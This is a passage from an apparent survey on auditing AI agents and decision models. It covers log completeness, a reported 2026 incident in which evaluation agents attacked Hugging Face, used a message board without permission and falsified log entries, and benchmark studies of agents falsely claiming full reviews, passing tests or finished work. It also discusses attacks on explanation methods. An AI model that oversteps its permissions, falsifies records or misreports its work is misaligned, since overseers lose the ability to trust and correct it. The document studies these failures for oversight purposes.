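One bad email was enough to contradict the claim about March, but a good one did very little to support it. Zhao and colleagues prove that this asymmetry is unavoidable under some simplifying assumptions. They assume that the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) can leave actions out of its records but never invents any, and that independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them.

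The proof compares two possible histories. In the first, the agent sends emails a and b, both with valid grants, and logs them. In the second, it does the same, then sends c without a grant and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, so an auditor who reads only the agent's log must give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" in the first, so the only verdict she can safely give is "undecidable".

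By the same reasoning, the evidence must meet three conditions before an auditor can call a claim of this sort supported. The first is coverage, which requires evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation, such as a gateway log that the agent does not write. The second is authorisation. If the policy requires a person's approval, an independent record must show that she approved this recipient and this attachment, because a general "yes" in the agent's own log would look the same whether or not anyone had given it. The third is that the auditor has to check completeness separately from integrity, because signatures and checkpoints cannot help her find an email that the agent never logged.

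All of this would be familiar to a financial auditor, but a company's payments leave traces at its bank and its suppliers, while many of an agent's actions leave none outside its own log. Zhao and colleagues therefore advise firms to send important actions through a component that the agent does not control and that keeps its own record. If a product is said to have tamper-proof logs, a buyer should ask which of its records are written by something other than the agent.

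This argument relies heavily on independence, but in the worked case the firm's own staff run the authorisation server and export the gateway's log. This arrangement protects the auditor against a faulty agent, and perhaps against the team that runs it, but not against a firm that wants to deceive her. Nobody has tested the method on real records. Zhao and colleagues suggest planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some of the evidence and counting how often the method gives the right verdict.

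### The records of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned from the records during six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, but OpenAI set the period the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. According to METR (2026), the research organisation where two of the three work, they had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had used without permission. They used these to reconstruct the order of events and establish that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. To test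 coverage, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one, and concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They also estimated that more than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the falsifications they found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones or successful deletions. They also could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use. Hugging Face had evidence that did not depend on OpenAI's records. The company says, in a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), that it recovered about 17,600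 of the attacker's actions from logs on an outside system that the agent had used.

Nine-tenths of the conversations would be a very good record for investigators of a human conspiracy this size. The falsified entries are more troubling than the missing conversations, because they break the assumption in Zhao's proofs that an agent's log never contains an action the agent did not take. They make it even harder to support a claim using the agent's own records, and they weaken any finding of a violation that relies on those records alone.

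### What it costs to record everything

A full log of an agent's work contains whatever the agent saw, such as payslips and bank statements for a loan, or a patient's history in a clinic. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging facts about an exchange in preference to its text, and using hashes or redacted summaries that point to fuller records under stricter access rules. This protects people but makes the auditor's work harder. She can use a hash to confirm that the contract she is holding is the one the agent sent, but if the firm has deleted the contract, she can't recover its contents from the hash. Someone also has to decide how long to keep the fuller records, because the amount of data that could be stolen grows the longer a firm keeps them.

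Logs of an AI system also record what employees do. A log of every approval by Alvarez includes when she starts work and how quickly she clicks. Ojewale and colleagues say that firms should not use audit trails as an excuse to monitor staff, and that they should record who looks at the logs. An employer that has already collected the data may ignore this advice.

Complete records also take up storage, and writing entries before and after each action takes computing time. Yu lists slower performance as a drawback of the design. A busy system can produce millions of entries, as Ojewale and colleagues point out, so people need software to search and summarise them.

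Reading the records may cost more than keeping them. Many of the transcripts in the Hugging Face case ran to millions of tokens each, far more than three people could read in six days. METR reports that the investigators handed most of the reading to AI agents and used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One initially missed a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and in one case played down an obvious deception.

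The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for this work. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on the same model. The investigators found no sign that it had lied to them, and were not confident they would have noticed if it had. They could not have done the work in the time they had without AI help. But an auditor in their position relies on one AI system's account of what another did as well as on the record, and has to spot-check that account against entries that are hard to understand out of context.

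A firm can avoid some of this by first deciding which claims it wants to be able to prove. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the second record contain only the fields that the decision rule needs, which for P-7 would be little more than the sender, the recipient, the attachment's hash and the time. Such a log is small, fairly private and quick to check, but it is useless for questions that nobody anticipated. If a client later asks whether one of the agent's emails gave away her identity, the auditor cannot tell from a list of recipients and hashes, and will have to find somebody who read the email.

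## Reports that AI agents write about their own work

Many users rely on the message an agent writes at the end of a task and don't read the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites interviews with 17 software developers who oversaw their agents mainly through spot checks and rules of thumb.

An auditor can check an agent's report of what it did more strictly than its stated reasons for doing it. She can't tell from the log whether an agent chose a supplier "because it was the most reliable", as it claims. But if it writes "I read all 100 files", she can count them, because the log contains each request to open a file and the text that came back. She can do this without knowing how the model works, or whether anything in it amounts to an intention to deceive. Researchers had to follow emergency doctors around to check their notes, but software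 has usually already recorded what an agent did.

### Claiming to have read every file

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test that compares an agent's final report with the record of its work. The paper counts an agent as overclaiming if it claims to have done work that the record shows it did not do. An agent that reads half the files and reports having read half is not overclaiming, however poor its review.

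The study tested twelve models on five tasks. Three involved program code: auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing a company's infrastructure settings, and deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. The other two were checking 240 mathematical proofs and planning a software team's work from 519 documents. For every task, the agent had to write a one-page brief and was instructed to report how it had scoped its review. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

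To measure coverage, the researchers listed the lines in each file that appeared in no other file. A file counted as touched if at least one of those lines appeared in a tool's output, for example because the agent opened the file or ran a search that returned the line. Seeing the file's name in a folder did not count. Reading by subagents, which are further agents that the main agent starts and instructs, also counted. This measure is generous, since one line of a very long file was enough. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each report with the list of untouched files and classified what the report disclosed.

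Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). A reviewer can reasonably search for the important files and skip the rest, as long as she tells the reader. Agents disclosed the gap in only 152 of the 774 reports (19.6%). They falsely claimed a complete review in 409 (52.8%), and in the other 213 (27.5%) they neither claimed this nor mentioned the gap. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading, for a combined rate of 80.4%.

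The models differed in how they misled the reader. These are some of the results, from 100 runs per model:

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Gap disclosed | Gap not mentioned | Complete review falsely claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
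| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 |

Grok-4.6's reports rarely made a false claim but usually omitted that the review was incomplete, while Claude Opus 5's reports always stated how much had been reviewed, and most of them stated it falsely. An omission is probably less of a problem for a careful reader, who can notice that the brief doesn't state its scope and ask, whereas a false statement gives her no reason to ask. Counting both omissions and false statements, the share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

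The false claims concealed real failures. Researchers had planted between one and four defects in each task, such as a billing service that stored full card numbers. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed the most, 76.8%, but their readers had a warning. Agents missed defects mainly because they had not read the files, not because they made false claims. They reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the relevant lines had appeared in their tool output, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

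These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and spread the evidence across many files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. But every task was feasible, and nobody had broken the agents' tools or told the agents to hide anything.

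### What short reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. Their main measure is omission, the share of an agent's logged actions that its final report does not refer to:

omission = 1 − (logged actions that the report refers to ÷ all logged actions)

In the 5,115 sessions with a usable log and report, reports left out an average of 90.6% of the agent's actions. This share was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

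A short report can still be good. A typical session had 59 actions, and a developer would learn very little from a message that listed them all. The measure also makes short reports look worse than they are, because each claim could match at most one action. For example, if an agent describes 59 actions in four sentences, the report gets credit for at most four actions, or 7%, even if one of the sentences is "I updated all 30 test files" and accurately covers half the session.

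A second measure, recoverability, estimates how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. A language model received only the report and listed the types of action described or implied in it, such as reading, writing or running a command. The researchers compared this list with the log and gave it a score from 0 to 1, with missing and invented actions both lowering the score. The average was 0.20. Length also limits this score, because a list of four correct actions would score only 0.13 against a log of 59.

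Neither figure is therefore good evidence that agents report dishonestly, but both show that a report can't replace the log. A more worrying finding comes from 2,327 sessions in which the agent had stated a plan beforehand. The further the agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the logged actions (a correlation of 0.55). The comparison is coarse, because it uses only the order of broad types of action and a typical report contained four claims. If the finding is right, though, reports are least informative when an agent has changed course, which is presumably when a developer most needs to know what happened.

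Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how common false claims are. They used simple rules to match some claims to the log and a language model to judge the rest, which classified 35.3% of claims as unsupported. They then checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand. The model had found support for 67% of these claims, but the human checker found support for only 36%, and the two agreed little more often than chance would predict. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion about the rate of false claims. The hand check doesn't give a reliable rate either, because they deliberately sampled across the model's different verdicts, and only from claims that the rules had failed to match.

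One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching through test files without running any tests. Another reported creating a pull request, a proposal to merge new code into a project, although its log contained only commands for reading. Claims about outcomes like these are harder to check than claims about actions, because an auditor has to find the step that established the outcome.

### Building software and writing research papers

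Coding agents can also misreport the software they deliver. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, then compared 61 of the coding agents' final reports with the records of the work. They counted a report as unsupported only if something in those records contradicted it. AI tools proposed the classifications and the researchers reviewed them.

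The records contradicted nine of the 40 reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. With so few reports, the true rate in the second group could still be above 10%, and a report that admits failure also makes fewer claims that could be false. It still makes sense for a user with little time to check the reports that claim success first.

In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both test cases. The file it delivered differed from every version it had run, so the claim may have been true of an earlier draft. The agents that the coding agents built also misreported their work. In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered a modified version of an existing agent, the modified agent reported at least one result that its own records contradicted. One reported applying a change exactly once, but its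 record showed that it had never applied it.

Agents that write research papers make a less obvious kind of error when they attach real numbers to the wrong results. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numbers from 18 agent-written papers by hand. The papers came from a benchmark in which nine agents each ran experiments on 15 open scientific problems and wrote up the results. About four in five of the numbers without proper support did exist in the agent's files, but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run. For example, a paper might report a standard deviation as an average.

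An auditor who only checks whether a number appears in the files could easily miss such errors. This check accepted between 87% and 95% of the misattributed numbers. The remaining unsupported numbers did not appear in the files at all, but the agent did not necessarily invent them, because it may have calculated a result without saving it.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How coding agents fail their users*, started from problems that users had noticed. They analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and identified episodes in which the agent's behaviour conflicted with what the developer wanted. Smyth and colleagues report that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of these episodes. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's summary of the study, most of the episodes took up developers' effort and reduced their trust but did no lasting damage.

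In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 descriptions of agents failing their users. In 679 of these (10.3%), the user complained that the agent had misreported its actions. One agent reported that it had updated all 15 files, but the user discovered that it had left one unchanged.

The percentages in all these studies answer different questions:

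| Study | What the researchers counted | Out of what | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Reports that concealed a gap or falsely claimed full coverage | Incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | The same reports | All reviews | 54.6% |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Actions that the report did not mention | All actions in a session | 90.6% on average |
| Wang and colleagues | Final reports that the records contradicted | All final reports examined | 14.8% |
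| Alfaqeeh and colleagues | Numbers taken from the wrong source | Unsupported numbers in the sample | About 80% |
| Tang and colleagues | Episodes of inaccurate self-reporting | Episodes of misaligned behaviour | 22.6% |
| Mittal and colleagues | Complaints about misreported actions | Failures that users described | 10.3% |

Tang's figure would rise if agents made fewer mistakes of other kinds but misreported their work just as often. The Reddit figure depends on who chooses to post, and people can complain only about false reports they have discovered. Mittal and colleagues do not treat the Reddit figure as an estimate of how common the problem is. They also surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated misreported actions among the failures that are both serious and hard to notice, so there may be many that nobody complains about.

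None of these figures measures the probability that an agent's report on an ordinary task contains a false claim. The coding-session study came closest, but its check on claims failed.

There is little evidence on the newest models. OverclaimBench did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Both seem to have been tested in the research benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues analysed, where an agent listed as "astra-6" passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 papers, compared with six for the older "sol-5.6". Claude Opus 5.5 passed on four and Opus 5 on none. These results suggest improvement, but the check covers more than reporting, and GPT-6 Astra was also the judge. When the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 judge a sample of 30 papers using different software, it passed twice as many of them as the official judge had.

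### Possible causes

The leading explanation for agents' false claims of success is that training rewards the appearance of success. If the people or programs that score an agent's attempts during training can't tell whether it did the work, a false claim may score higher than an honest admission of a gap. The problem could also arise without any scoring errors if the training tasks were so easy that the agent always finished them, because nothing in training would then have distinguished finishing the work from reporting that it was finished.

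OpenAI has supported the first version of this explanation. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company attributed false claims by o3, one of its earlier models, to scoring that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench had misleading reports. Perhaps the training worked for impossible tasks but not for tedious ones. Nobody can tell how much the new training helped without comparing GPT-5.6 to a version trained the old way. Smyth and colleagues did not vary the training of any model, so their results don't establish what caused the misleading reports.

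False reports may also arise because agents lose track of their work in long sessions. Some of those in AgentSWE fit this explanation. GPT-5.5, for instance, described improvements from its fourth version of a program when the benchmark had kept the third, which had scored higher. The evidence from OverclaimBench is mixed. Agents read the smallest share of the lines in the two tasks with the largest collections, but every collection was small enough for each model to take in at once. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material also claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Forgetting is unlikely to explain the claims of agents that had read less than a tenth, because they had little to forget.

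Some false reports may describe what the model expected to find, an interpretation that Smyth and colleagues propose but did not test. When they gave a model a single faulty proof to approve, it sometimes corrected the faulty step in its report without mentioning the change, and certified that it had checked the argument line by line. People in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments did something a little similar when they explained their choices using general beliefs about what causes such choices.

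Subagents could add further errors, because the main agent may pass on their self-reports without checking them. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on reports in this way. They tested the effect of delegation by running six models 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half the runs and prohibiting them in the other half.

Agents reported 69.6% of the planted defects with subagents and 49.9% without them. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews in 600 runs fell from 342 to 195. The number of incomplete reviews with a misleading report also fell, from about 276 to about 183, although their share of incomplete reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. A company that wants fewer misleading reports should therefore probably allow subagents. Agents working alone also made many false claims, so unchecked reports from subagents can't be the main cause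 of misleading reports.

### Reports that software can check

The simplest remedy is to let ordinary software write the factual part of the report. It could list the files opened, commands run, tests completed and messages sent directly from the log, leaving the model to write only the parts that need judgement. It could also include the coverage measure from OverclaimBench. A line such as "61 of 100 files opened" under each brief would have made a false claim of complete coverage obvious. Mittal and colleagues similarly recommend screenshots or short video replays as evidence of how the agent did the work.

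None of the studies described here tested whether such reports help people catch more errors. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite earlier experiments in which an interface designed to help people find errors in agents' work raised users' confidence more than their accuracy. A report from the log can contain only what the software recorded, and it doesn't show how well the model used what it read. In OverclaimBench, even the agents that accessed every file missed almost a third of the defects.

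Another approach keeps the agent's own report but links each claim to a log entry. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking a claim about an action to the step that performed it, and a claim about an outcome to the step that verified it. Software could then flag "All tests pass" if the log contains no test run. It would also have to check that the test came after the last change to the code. Otherwise GPT-5.6 Sol could have supported its claim about the final program with a test of an earlier version. Comparing the hashes of the tested and delivered files would show whether they differ.

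For numbers in research papers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that uses no language model. It works in three steps:

1. It searches the agent's result files for values that match the number in the paper after rounding.
2. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around each match, and gives a higher score if they share more words.
3. It repeats the search with slightly different numbers as decoys. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It certifies the original only if its score exceeds a fixed threshold and beats every decoy.

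One paper reported a half-chain entropy of 0.8749. The checker found 0.87487 in a result file under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits" and certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries, but the best match was a setting the agent had chosen for the experiment. The checker did not certify this result, and the human reviewers also concluded that the number came from the wrong source.

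People judged 78 of the 85 certified numbers to be traceable to the right source. But the checker certified only about a quarter of the numbers, and most of the others were traceable too (57% in one sample and 72% in another). A missing certificate is therefore not evidence that a claim is false, and someone still has to check the uncertified numbers. When the researchers gave that job to Claude Opus 5.5, it recovered more of the traceable numbers than the checker but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. The model that judged claims in the coding sessions was also too lenient, so a company that uses one AI system to check another's reports should first test the checking system on claims that people have verified.

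## Explanations calculated from a model's inputs and outputs

A log can show that a scoring model refused an applicant, but not whether her income or her payment history mattered more. A calculated explanation can often show which mattered more. It doesn't rely on what a model writes about itself, so it avoids the false claims found in agents' reports. It can still mislead, because somebody has to choose which input changes to test and how to summarise the results.

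### Three questions about one refusal

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, looked at when American law makes people explain their decisions and what it expects to hear. They concluded that an explanation should help to answer at least one of three questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
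- Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

Take an invented lender that scores applicants with a very simple model:

score = 0.04 × income − 0.5 × missed payments

Income is in thousands of dollars a year, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.6. An applicant with an income of 30 and two missed payments scores 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2, so the lender refuses her.

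Anyone who can run this model can investigate all three questions without seeing the formula. To check whether a higher income would have helped, an investigator submits the same application with an income of 40 and gets a score of 0.6. If the dispute is about race, the investigator can change only the applicant's race and see whether the decision changes. Doshi-Velez and colleagues consider this an important advantage, because a company can explain a decision without revealing its trade secrets.

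That test is less useful when race is not an input. A model can get much the same information from other data, such as where people shop or which college they attended, and changing the entry for race would then have no effect. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore argue that developers need to collect the sensitive information they want to protect, to check whether other inputs are acting as substitutes for it. They also warn that if a question about age comes up only in court, and nobody recorded the applicants' ages, an investigator will struggle to find out which inputs acted as substitutes for age.

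### Checking an explanation against the model

Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose a test for explanations called local counterfactual faithfulness. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that predicts the model's decision from the same inputs. The explanation passes if the rule and the model agree about a given applicant, and still agree after small changes to her data. The test is "local" because the rule only has to work for cases like hers, and "counterfactual" because it has to work for hypothetical versions of her data.

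Suppose the lender tells the applicant that it refuses people with incomes below 40, or that it refuses people with more than one missed payment. Both rules predict her refusal correctly, but neither survives every small change:

| Application | Score | Model's decision | "Income below 40" predicts | "More than one missed payment" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 30, two missed | 0.2 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
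| Income 35, two missed | 0.4 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Income 40, two missed | 0.6 | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| Income 30, one missed | 0.7 | Approve | Refuse | Approve |

A rule that combines them, "refuse if income is below 40 and there is more than one missed payment", gets all four right. It fails further away, since it predicts approval for someone with an income of 20 and one missed payment, who would score only 0.3. Whether that counts against the rule depends on how large a change is still "small", which the person running the test has to decide. In an example from Doshi-Velez and colleagues, an explanation of how a doctor treated a frail, elderly patient should hold for a similar patient who is less frail, but nobody would expect it to hold for a young one with cancer.

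The test is useful in practice because it produces a number. A regulator could require that a minimum share of a lender's explanations pass, or look more closely at the applicants whose explanations fail.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the decision. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, describe a method that treats finding one as a search. The software looks for an altered application, c, that makes the following sum as small as possible:

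λ(f(c) − T)² + d(c, x)

Here x is the real application, c is the altered one, f(c) is the model's score for c, and T is the target score. The first part of the sum is large if f(c) misses T. The second part, d(c, x), is the distance between the two applications, which is large if the software has changed the application a lot. λ sets how much the score matters compared with the distance, and the method raises λ to force the score to T.

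For the refused applicant, T is 0.6. She would be approved if her income were 40 or if she had one fewer missed payment. Both statements are true, but an explanation that mentioned only income would suggest earning more and give her no reason to check her payment record. If one of the missed payments is her bank's mistake, she could have it corrected this week.

The formula picks the closest of these, and the distance depends on the units. If the software adds up the changes with income in thousands, she is 10 units away from the higher income and one unit away from the better payment record, so it would recommend the better payment record. With income in hundreds of thousands, she is 0.1 units away from the higher income, and the software would recommend that instead. The software also has to be limited to whole numbers of missed payments, or it might recommend a record with 1.2 missed payments.

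Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that a counterfactual can be exact, because the software has run the model on the altered application. Their main worry is that it may be irrelevant to the person who receives it, since it shows only one alternative. A lender could reduce this problem by offering several counterfactuals, but each would hold only for this version of the model and only if the rest of the application stayed the same. An applicant who changes jobs to earn more might come back to find that the lender has updated its model, or that the model also uses the length of time people have been in their jobs.

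### Feature attribution

Feature attribution estimates how much each of a model's inputs, also called features, raised or lowered a score. Two of the best-known approaches are LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and Shapley values.

LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case:

1. The software makes many altered copies of the application. In each copy, some features keep the applicant's values and others get replacement values.
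2. It runs the model on every copy.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original application.
4. It fits a formula that adds up a separate effect for each feature. These effects are the explanation.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. One version compares the applicant's score with a reference applicant's. The software starts with the reference applicant's data, switches one feature at a time to the applicant's value, and records how much each switch changes the score. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the changes for each feature. These averages always add up to the difference between the two scores.

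Suppose the reference has an income of 45 and no missed payments, which gives a score of 1.8. If the software switches the income first, the score falls to 1.2, a change of −0.6. Switching the missed payments then lowers it to 0.2, a change of −1.0. The opposite order gives the same two changes because the formula only adds its parts. Missed payments are the main reason for the refusal because they lower the score more. LIME would produce the same numbers if it used the reference's data as its replacement values.

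The order in which the software switches features matters if they affect the score jointly. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in refusal letters, which calculates Shapley values and reports the largest. In the paper's example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Whichever of the two joint factors is switched second gets all 4 points, so each averages 2 across the possible orders. A letter with room for two reasons would therefore name the late payments and the inquiries.

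Yet correcting either joint factor would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the reasons in the letter. If the lender had the wrong figure for her credit use, the applicant would not know to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would place both joint factors above the reasons in the letter, but it would miss causes in other cases. If a lender imposes the same penalty for having one or both of two problems, an applicant with both would see no improvement from fixing just one, so the ranking would give neither problem any weight.

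### Choosing the reference applicant

The invented lender could compare the same refused applicant with somebody else:

| Reference applicant | Reference's score | Contribution of income | Contribution of missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 45, none missed | 1.8 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| Income 60, one missed | 1.9 | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| Income 40, two missed | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Income 27.5, one missed | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.5 |

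If the applicant is instead compared with someone who has an income of 60 and one missed payment, the main reason for her refusal is income. The model and the applicant are the same, and both calculations are correct, but each explains why she did worse than a different person. A standard for refusal reasons therefore has to set the point of comparison, or two lenders with identical models could give identical applicants different reasons.

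Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval line, because applicants want to know where they fell short of approval rather than how they differ from an ideal customer. The official guidance on American lending rules mentions applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and all applicants, as possible comparison groups. The Wells Fargo researchers discuss several references but illustrate their procedure with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every input.

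Choosing a reference at the approval line still doesn't produce a single explanation. The last two applicants in the table both score exactly 0.6. Compared with one of them, the refused applicant's only problem is her income, but compared with the other, her income is slightly in her favour. A lender could average over many applicants near the line, but someone would still have to decide which applicants to include.

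The choice of which applicants to compare against can affect an explanation more than errors in the model do. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit applications, so they knew every applicant's true risk. In each of five runs, they compared each of 400 refused applicants with 50 applicants who had narrowly passed. When they replaced these 50 with narrow passers whom the model's decision trees had grouped most often with the refused applicant, the main reason changed for 32% of the refused applicants. When they kept the original 50 and replaced the model with the true risk formula, the main reason changed for about 7%.

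One simulated applicant had a serious recent late payment and was using 53% of her credit limit. When she was compared with applicants in general who had narrowly passed, late payments were by far the main reason for her refusal, and her use of credit counted very slightly in her favour. When she was compared with more similar applicants, who had all had late payments too but used only 27% of their limits on average, the main reason was her use of credit. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large, but a lender could have sent her a letter giving either reason, and each would have suggested a different way to improve her chances.

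### Why methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem of different methods giving conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 said they had often seen this happen. One had seen two explanations of a loan refusal that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it.

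Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four collections of data. One model was a neural network (a model with many layers of calculation) that used seven facts about criminal defendants. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of those facts tended to run in opposite directions for several defendants. The methods agreed even less on a model that sorted news articles by topic. Among the 11 most important words, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. Results for photographs were mixed. LIME and a Shapley method almost agreed about which regions of an image mattered (a correlation of 0.90), but two other methods gave practically unrelated rankings of individual pixels.

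The invented loan model shows how methods can disagree without any mistake. Some methods use the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes as each feature changes. It is 0.04 for income and −0.5 for missed payments, so missed payments look more important. Another method multiplies the gradient by the applicant's value for each feature. This gives 0.04 × 30 = 1.2 for income and −0.5 × 2 = −1.0 for missed payments, so income looks more important. These two kinds of method were among the pairs that disagreed strongly in the experiments with defendants.

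People who use these methods at work had no good way to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and industry practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Later work has mostly traced the disagreement to choices hidden in the methods. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) notes that a relevant feature can become irrelevant when the reference changes, as missed payments did in the third row of the table above. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the reference as one of five choices that define a method. Another is what it means for a feature to be "absent", since a lender can't score someone with no income entry.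 They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy every property on a short, reasonable list. If so, better software won't remove the disagreement. Sarpong and Commey instead propose a ten-item checklist for reporting an attribution's assumptions.

LIME's explanations also vary somewhat by chance, because it works from a random sample of altered cases. In one test on artificial data, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found that results based on LIME were less stable than those based on Shapley values.

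*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train the model itself so that explanation methods disagree less about it. This might help the people who use the explanations, but it should not reassure an auditor much, because two methods that agree can both be wrong, and the error is harder to notice when they never conflict.

Measures of how faithful an explanation is also disagree, so measuring faithfulness doesn't always settle which explanation to use. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has a past bankruptcy or no income, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the bankruptcy scores well on sufficiency, because the bankruptcy alone would have led to a refusal, but badly on comprehensiveness, because the lender would have refused her even without the bankruptcy. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations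 in opposite orders, and that each can also conflict with a third measure. They conclude that faithfulness is a general requirement that leaves several details open, and that people have to settle these according to the explanation's purpose. An applicant who wants to know what to fix needs comprehensiveness more, since the lender would still refuse her if she fixed only the bankruptcy.

### Explanations chosen to mislead

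A lender can exploit this freedom to hide something without falsifying anything. If the invented lender would prefer to talk about missed payments, it can use the reference with an income of 45, and if it would prefer to talk about income, it can use the one with an income of 60. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that a company could choose an explanation that discourages people from contesting a decision, for example by naming an acceptable factor that stands in for a legally protected one.

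A dishonest lender could also manipulate these explanations. LIME and many Shapley methods run the model on artificial applicants, some of whom have combinations of features that are rare in real people. The lender could add software that detects these combinations and scores them with a harmless formula, while scoring real applicants with a discriminatory one. The explanation would then describe the harmless formula. Krishna and colleagues cite research by Slack and colleagues that demonstrated attacks on both LIME and Shapley methods. Sarpong and Commey cite other work in which researchers manipulated attributions almost at will while barely changing the prediction.

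An auditor is in a stronger position if she calculates the explanation herself. She needs the version of the model that made the decision, the applicant's data as the model received it, and a reference fixed before anyone saw the results. A good log supplies the first two. She could also submit realistic test applications through the same channel as ordinary customers, so that the lender's software would have trouble distinguishing them from real ones.

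### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) argues that institutions should avoid most of these problems by not using opaque models for important decisions. She argues that any separate explanation of such a model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the model. An explanation that matches 90% of a model's decisions is wrong about the other 10%, and a person reading it can't tell whether the decision about her is one of them.

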